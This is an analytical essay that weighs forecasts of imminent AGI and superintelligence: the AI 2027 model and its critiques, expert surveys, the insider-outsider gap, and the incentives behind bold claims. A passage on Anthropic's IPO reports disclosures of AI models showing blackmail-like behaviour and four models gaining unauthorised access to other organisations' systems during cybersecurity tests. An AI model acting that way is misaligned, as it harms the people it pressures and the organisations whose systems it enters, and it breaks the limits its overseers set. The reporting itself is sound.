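Altman's forecast is hard to grade because the word "may" means it can't be proved wrong, and "join the workforce" has no agreed meaning. But companies were paying for coding agents by the end of 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Sixteen months after he spoke, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code at his company, which was ahead of most others in using AI to write code.

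By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five well-known predictions. It marks the forecasts by Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei as missed and counts only the Olympiad gold as a hit. These results are compatible with Todd's verdict on company leaders because he considers how late an event was, while the scorecard records only whether it happened by the deadline. Todd says that a listener would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18.

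The second method is fairer to someone who sees where a technology is heading, but under it a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three can count as "slightly too optimistic". Something promised in six months would then arrive a year late. If a forecast of superintelligence in three years were wrong by the same factor, superintelligence would arrive in nine years, which few people would call imminent.

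Sceptics have been badly wrong about particular tasks. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of his exams by 2029, and GPT-4 earned its first A two months later. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. When sceptics have been right, they have mostly been doubting broad claims, such as that AGI would arrive by a given year or that an occupation would disappear. The company leaders were roughly right about what AI would soon be able to do, but premature about what would follow from it.

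### How *AI 2027* got its dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of imminent superintelligence and, unusually, came with a model. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the model in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and that the company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. In *AI 2027*'s scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

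They had two methods. The simpler one began with METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, then 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would do. They gave a 40 to 45 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. In that case n doublings take:

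4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The table shows what this formula gives, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the model's smaller adjustments.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |

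The two men's disagreement about the horizon amounts to a difference of more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months if doublings get shorter.

The second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which they expected top scores in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack, such as the ability to handle large codebases or to work without feedback, estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, and added up the times. Lifland's middle estimates total about 43 months, Jurkovic's 33, and those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch 75. Most of the individual estimates were educated guesses. The model then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up the research.

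In these models, 2027 was among the most likely single years. But the estimates had a long tail of late dates, so the overall medians, the years by which the event is more likely than not to have happened, were later: 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. The project's own forecasters therefore expected events to happen later than in the scenario, which readers can't tell from its title.

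The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* points out that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, wherever it starts. On that curve, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still be a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. One reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date stayed in 2026. titotal also objected that the figure of 10 per cent had no good justification and no allowance for uncertainty.

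Mowshowitz replied, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that titotal demanded too close a fit to past data. He may be right, but the curve is still flawed because its forecast barely depends on how capable AI is at the start. Lifland checked the critique for errors, accepted some of its points and dropped one of his arguments for acceleration. He had already updated both methods in May, which moved their medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The team later found a bug that had brought the median forward by about nine months. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program could have AI speeding up research threefold, when the team had intended less than twofold.

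### How the scenario has fared

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion |
| Leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic, about $65 billion |
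| Leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals | At most two months ahead of its American rivals |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months behind |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. The forecasters were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they average the predictions. In February, counting each prediction separately instead of grouping them by subject would have given 75 to 84 per cent. Even the lowest of these figures is a good result for a scenario that Marcus had dismissed as fiction. The scenario places the step from automated coding to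 superintelligence in 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The forecast was fairly accurate even though the accompanying model was badly built, because the near-term predictions depended mostly on recent trends continuing, which they did. The faulty part of the curve affects the predictions for later dates, which have not yet arrived.

Naam disputes that even the scenario's near-term predictions have come true. The tasks that AI can do reliably inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the scenario implies, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October.

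The forecasters' dates have moved later and then earlier. In December 2025 a rebuilt version of the model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported this as a change of mind that moved superintelligence to 2034. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman one, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

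In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI doubled their speed, that the gain over normal speed would double every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. If AI was making programmers only 20 per cent faster, the top of the range in METR's trial, the same calculation gives May 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives overall medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

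Less than three months later they changed their minds again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is a harder milestone than automated coding, so Lifland's forecast moved earlier by well over two years. The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that the use of AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They readily admit that the model was wrong, this time because it predicted slower progress than occurred.

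It is a good sign when a forecaster is willing to move a date in either direction, but a date was never very firm if one heavily redacted report could move it by two years. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall speed-up, the team's calculation would give about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50 per cent.

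Kokotajlo's supporters also point to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he predicted $100 million training runs, American export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Its predictions about propaganda were too pessimistic. According to Second Thoughts, one of the authors has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared.

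Readers noticed the 2021 story partly because it came true. If 200 people had published such scenarios and each had a 2 per cent chance of looking prescient by luck, about four would have looked prescient. *AI 2027* is the better test, because Kokotajlo was already known when he helped to write it, and a second fairly accurate forecast is hard to attribute to luck. But the 2021 story stopped before superintelligence, and the period in which *AI 2027* predicts it has not yet arrived.

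### From benchmark scores to superintelligence

In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 2022 tournament likewise showed no clear link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much danger they expected in the long run.

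People can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how much one can infer from a benchmark about the distance to AGI. If both would have predicted the same score, that score cannot show which of them is right about AGI.

The standard warning comes from chess, where a computer became world champion, as Simon said it would, but general intelligence did not follow. *Comments on AI 2027* makes the same point about the *AI 2027* scenario, arguing that every time AI closes the known gaps, people discover new ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that it was usually clear that earlier benchmarks were nowhere near AGI, but conceded that people had once thought otherwise about chess. His reply has some force, because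 writing and testing research code is much closer to the work of building AI than chess is. But it depends on a judgement about which tasks matter, which a record of predicting benchmark scores does not test.

Revenue is somewhat better evidence than test results, because customers pay for work they find useful. It grew faster than almost anyone forecast, even people who expected AGI by 2030. This counts against sceptics who said better scores would not make AI more useful. But a company can earn $65 billion a year from an assistant that still needs a person to direct it.

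Sceptics' correct predictions should be discounted too. Someone who says every January that AGI will not come that year will be right every year until it does. Even if AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, that person would have about a one-in-three chance of being right ten years in a row.

Few forecasts resolved so far concern anything the two sides disagree about. The scenario's prediction of a superhuman coder in March 2027 is one of the first that does. Its authors now expect the coder to arrive months late, whereas Erdil's view implies a delay of many years.

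## Do experts outside the companies agree?

The typical expert in recent surveys agrees more with Erdil than with *AI 2027*. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The panel began with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some of the experts work in the AI industry, so not all are outsiders.

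### What the panel expected in spring 2026

In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when AGI would arrive, under a demanding definition. The AI must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

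Those dates make AGI look closer than the panel thinks it is, because they assume that it comes this century. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039 and passes 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough, because the medians may come from different people.

The question was also about AGI rather than superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, an article on the panel's earlier results, treats the two as the same thing. Superintelligence requires more capability than AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 would normally expect superintelligence no sooner. They could expect it sooner if they thought a company would keep it to itself, because it would then not count as commercially available.

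The panel's expectations have risen. In the summer of 2025, 38 per cent of experts thought AI's most likely rank in 2040 was "technology of the century", alongside electricity. Nine months later, 53 per cent of the same experts did. Superforecasters moved further, with their most common answer rising from "technology of the decade", the rank of credit cards, to "technology of the century". Most superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, so loyalty to the field cannot easily explain their change of mind. These answers predate the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, and the panel's dates may have moved again since.

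Two other answers from the same round are hard to reconcile. When the round began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took people an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so growth would have to slow abruptly in January 2027 to one doubling about every three years. A few experts may have had a reason to expect that, such as a shortage of chips, but it seems more likely that many didn't check one answer against the other. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos while the survey was still open.

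### Two questions, 69 years apart

The best evidence on how firmly experts hold their predicted dates comes from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the researchers questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

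| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 per cent chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to one group being more sceptical than the other. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

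The respondents' answers depended on how the question was asked, so they evidently had no date in mind and worked one out when they saw it. Their median is therefore nearly useless for choosing between the 2040s and the next century, and quoting 2047 without 2116 makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls such predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She adds that individual answers vary so widely that most must be far off, though the group as a whole might still judge well.

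Between 2022 and 2023, the two medians moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, and wording cannot explain the change because the questions stayed the same. Answers to the two versions also differ less for early dates, which matter most for claims of imminence. Even the version that produced earlier dates drew only a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Whichever question they answered, researchers in 2023 thought it possible but unlikely that machines would surpass people at everything within four years.

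About 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, which is ordinary for a survey of this size. The team tried to avoid attracting only people with strong views by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. One bias it found would make the forecasts later, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level machines sooner than others did but were less likely to respond. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but still lists the results as "coming soon".

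The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. In its first round, it asked panellists to predict how the panel would later vote on which of three scenarios best described AI progress by 2030, and reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panellist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will vote for "rapid progress" has not given rapid progress a 25 per cent chance. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, explained the error, and the Institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute still asks when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

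Who is asked can matter almost as much as how the question is worded. Half the respondents to Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median answer to nearly the same question in 2023. Some of the difference may reflect progress in AI since then. But Epoch describes its respondents as roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, and three-quarters of them gave human-level AI more than a 10 per cent chance of causing something as bad as human extinction.

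In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

The widest gap between insiders and outsiders appears in Anthropic's research. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in August, while the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the public's share had risen to 44 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain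 the rise, given such large samples. Coxon's resignation that month may have contributed, though he offered the public no new measurements.

Anthropic staff and the adults surveyed largely agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group think it can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expect it to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of adults. Privileged access could explain this gap, because staff who watch one model replace another may learn how fast the models improve. That would change their forecasts without changing their view of what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid is therefore wrong to argue that, if privileged access explained the gap, the groups would also disagree about the present.

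Familiarity with AI accounts for some of the gap between Anthropic's staff and US workers. On average, US workers think AI will be able to do 28 per cent of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff say 75 per cent. The figure is 33 per cent among Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40 per cent among those of them who use AI regularly. Technical work and regular AI use together are associated with only 12 points of the 47-point gap. The rest could reflect differences between jobs, since each person was judging their own. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* adds that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI and can often try unreleased models.

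Both groups expect considerable change. Anthropic's researchers calculated from people's answers how fast each group expects the US economy to be growing in 2030. The median was 17.1 per cent a year for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public, compared with growth of 2.2 per cent last year. Staff also expect AI to be able to do 95 per cent of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. That would be close to recursive self-improvement, but the forecast does not cover how far the resulting models would surpass people.

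### Do insiders know more, or did believers join?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed academics and company researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden take-off.

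The sample was small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part and ten of them came through personal contacts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Both findings can be right, because "industry" covers many firms besides the few that train the most capable models. Working at a frontier company may predict a good deal about a person's forecasts even though working in industry in general seems to predict little.

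People in the interviews gave two explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said that insiders had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. The second explanation could produce a large gap even if nobody changed their mind after joining. The odds of expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are about 10 to 1 among Anthropic's staff and 0.64 to 1 among US adults. Without any changes of mind, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as other people to join Anthropic. That is plausible at a company whose founders already expected very powerful AI, since people who think such AI is a fantasy have little reason to apply.

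A single poll of staff can't separate the two explanations. A company could test them by asking recruits for their forecasts before they start and again a year later. If selection is the full explanation, their answers should change no more than those of similar people outside. A larger change wouldn't necessarily reflect new evidence, because a year among believers could also shift their views. Field and his colleagues interviewed four former company researchers, who held mixed views, but four people are too few to show how beliefs change after someone leaves.

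Academics also face social pressure, and concern for status could sustain doubt in universities just as it could sustain belief in the companies. One academic told the interviewers that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73 per cent of AI experts but 23 per cent of the US public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. The experts may be more positive because they know more about this, or because they like the technology they chose to work on.

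### Eminent scientists on both sides

Some of the best-known scientists who think superhuman AI is near do not work for AI companies. Hinton had already left Google when he said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be five to 20 years away. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gave the same range that year. That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so only its early end is imminent. LeCun thinks today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but he now runs a start-up pursuing a different approach and so has a stake in being right. Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, both academics, also doubt that machines are about to surpass people at everything.

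The three prizewinners helped invent the methods behind today's AI and have access to much the same published evidence. Their disagreement suggests that deep technical knowledge is not enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Citing one of them is also no argument, since anyone on the other side can cite another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, describes experts as divided over whether automated research could dramatically speed up AI progress. It cites a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting and superforecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

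### Is there really no consensus?

Critics such as O'Sullivan are right that experts do not broadly agree that superintelligence is near. In the spring of 2026 the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not expect even AGI within a few years. Experts also disagree about much narrower questions. In 2025 a quarter of the panel gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. The following year Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

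Experts agree more about whether advanced AI will arrive than about when. The median expert gives AGI an 80 per cent chance this century, and only two of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Critics who call superintelligence a fairy tale therefore cannot claim expert consensus either.

Without a consensus, nobody can defend a date of 2028 by saying that scientists agree on it. The lack of consensus would be strong evidence against such a date only if experts could usually tell when a technology like this was close, and the 69-year gap gives little reason to think they can. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from AI, looked at five groups of forecasters. It found that every group had moved its dates earlier, and that none was reliable enough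 to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

Experts' doubts still deserve some weight, since superforecasters, who have less reason to protect the field's reputation, gave similar dates. But a legislator who adopted the panel's odds from the spring would still plan for roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 and a smaller chance of superintelligence by then.

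## How far should insiders be believed?

Legislators who find the experts divided still have to decide whom to trust, and most of them can't check the technical claims. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. He proposed five sources of evidence that don't require the layperson to become a specialist.

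### Five tests for a layperson

The first is the arguments themselves. Laypeople usually can't judge an expert's premises, but they can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the one who answers probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because people can train for them.

The second is agreement from other experts, which counts for less than it seems to. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if:

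P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If an employee backs 80 per cent of his chief executive's true forecasts and 40 per cent of the false ones, his backing doubles the odds that a forecast is right. If he backs 80 per cent of both, his backing leaves the odds unchanged.

Third, a layperson can ask what independent judges think of each expert. Goldman includes degrees and professional posts here, since other specialists award them.

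The fourth test concerns interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. An interest can produce such a gap without anyone lying, because it can affect which questions a researcher asks and which results look convincing.

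Goldman thinks the fifth test, track record, may be the best. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130, but on the day anyone in the right place can look up and see whether it happens. An expert whose checkable predictions are repeatedly right has earned some trust on questions that laypeople can't yet check.

The table applies the tests to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, who thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade.

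| Test | Amodei | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | AI increasingly builds the next AI. Much of his evidence is inside Anthropic | AI still fails at many tasks people can do. Anyone can check the examples, but they go out of date quickly |
| Agreement | Strong inside frontier companies, where people share much of the same evidence | The typical expert surveyed in spring 2026 also expected a long wait |
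| Independent appraisal | He led research at OpenAI, and METR confirmed that Anthropic's progress had sped up | He is an emeritus professor at New York University, in psychology and neural science |
| Interests | A large stake in Anthropic | Books and a newsletter that depend partly on his reputation as a sceptic |
| Track record | Too early in predicting that AI would write 90 per cent of code | Right that AGI would not arrive in 2025, wrong to call a forecast of AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy" |

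Neither man does better on every test, and adding up the rows would be a mistake because which man to believe depends on what a listener wants to know. Amodei is the better guide to what models will be able to do in the next year or so. He sees them early, and what company leaders predict about such things has generally happened, though later than they said. Marcus has done better on sweeping claims. A prediction that superintelligence is about to arrive is a sweeping claim, but his position has been the easier one so far, since "not yet" has been right every year since 1956.

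Track records also help less here than in astronomy. Astronomers had predicted many eclipses before anyone trusted them about the next one. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting superintelligence, so a layperson has to judge which of someone's earlier forecasts resemble this one, and that takes some of the expertise a layperson lacks.

### What a bold claim can earn

Critics concentrate on the fourth test. They argue that listeners should heavily discount bold claims from people who run AI companies, because those people gain from making the claims whether or not they are true.

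Investment is the clearest incentive. Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the market expected the company to raise about $100 billion, at a value as high as $2 trillion, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so $2 trillion is about 30 times annual sales at that rate. A buyer who pays that much is betting on enormous growth, which AI that could do most mental work would supply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

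Bold claims can also bring influence over regulation. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, describes how Sam Altman proposed licences for AI developers in testimony to Congress that year, but said his scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". Senators praised his frankness, and he avoided difficult questions about privacy and copyright. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with companies soon afterwards covered only models more powerful than any that existed at the time. An opinion column in ITWeb argues that firms promising extraordinary capabilities can become indispensable advisers on how to govern themselves. The columnist adds that the industry first asked for money to deliver abundance, and now cites the danger as another reason to ask for more.

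This last point is close to an idea called criti-hype, a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He complained that critics of technology accept companies' inflated claims about their products and merely call the effects harmful instead of good. For example, a critic who says that Facebook's adverts can control people's minds is repeating, disapprovingly, what Facebook would like advertisers to believe. Vice applied the idea to warnings that AI will kill everyone, remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. In this version, the company itself raises the alarm, and customers take it as a sign that the product is powerful.

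Criti-hype explains some warnings better than others. A company's warning that its model is frighteningly capable could work as an advertisement. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors about behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models, including its own. The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These disclosures are harder to explain as advertising, because they would not attract a customer such as a bank.

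Even where the incentive is real, it should reduce a listener's trust but not automatically eliminate it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chief executive would announce a great advance nine times in ten if it were real and six times in ten if it were not. His announcement multiplies the odds that the advance is real by 9/6, or 1.5, so a listener who started at 20 per cent should move to about 27 per cent. If a person with nothing to gain would make the same announcement nine times in ten if it were true but only one time in ten if it were false, the listener should move to about 69 per cent. The executive's interest makes his announcement weaker evidence, but a listener should disregard it entirely only if the executive would make it equally often whether or not the advance was real.

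### Replies to the argument from interest

Defenders of the insiders reply that warnings invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement from leading figures at the major Western laboratories, including Amodei and chief scientists or co-founders from Google and OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

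Asking for regulation isn't always a sacrifice, though. O'Shaughnessy pointed out that licences would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete, which would suit the largest companies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. A company gives up much less when a rule slows every competitor equally than when it slows down alone. The case for sacrifice is stronger with the bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence outright, which the warnings helped to bring about, because it is hard to see how a company would profit from a ban.

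Other people risked or gave up money to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After a public outcry OpenAI let him keep them, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Jacob Coxon later gave up unvested shares.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such acts carry information. A signal is credible when a pretender would lose more than he gained by sending it, so that only people with the quality it signals will do so. Someone who cared only about money would have signed Kokotajlo's agreement. But a person who expects to gain readers and influence by resigning gives up less overall than the value of the lost shares.

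Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell issue similar warnings from universities, so a company salary can't explain their views. They do have reputations to protect, as do sceptics such as Marcus, who would lose much of his standing if machines surpassed people at everything next year. Goldman's rule is to prefer the unbiased expert when only one of two is biased. In this dispute both usually are, though the companies have far more money at stake.

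Critics accuse Amodei of exaggerating the danger to promote his company. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses him of understating it by telling readers to take it seriously but not too seriously, and of not calling for anything too burdensome. Both complaints appeal to his interests. If an interest can explain an alarming statement, a reassuring one and silence, it doesn't help a listener decide which to believe. A critic who uses this argument should say in advance what a self-interested company would *not* say, and then look for examples.

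### Emails and a prospectus

One way to look for examples is to compare what insiders say in public with what they say in private or when a false statement could land them in court.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024. His lawsuit made years of private messages public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In September 2017, during a dispute over turning OpenAI into a company, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship.

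When OpenAI introduced itself to the public in December 2015, it wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Here the founders were more cautious in public than in private, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of AGI had been only a sales pitch.

Private messages can still be self-interested, however. Altman's was a proposal to a billionaire who could pay for it. Sutskever's is better evidence, because he was risking the support of OpenAI's most important donor, who did stop giving. The lawsuit also revealed a 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, another founder, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. People can believe in a technology and hope to get rich from it, and these messages suggest that OpenAI's founders did both. They are weak evidence about timing, because a fight over who will control AGI makes sense even if AGI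 is decades away.

Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. American law lets buyers of new shares sue a company over material falsehoods and omissions in its prospectus. The legal protection for honest but mistaken forecasts doesn't cover a company's first share offering. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to list every risk they could think of and to avoid firm predictions.

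The famous warnings are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its IPO filing devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devoted about 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. According to Mills, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in that of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. A long list may reflect how lawyers write filings in 2026 more than how dangerous a product is.

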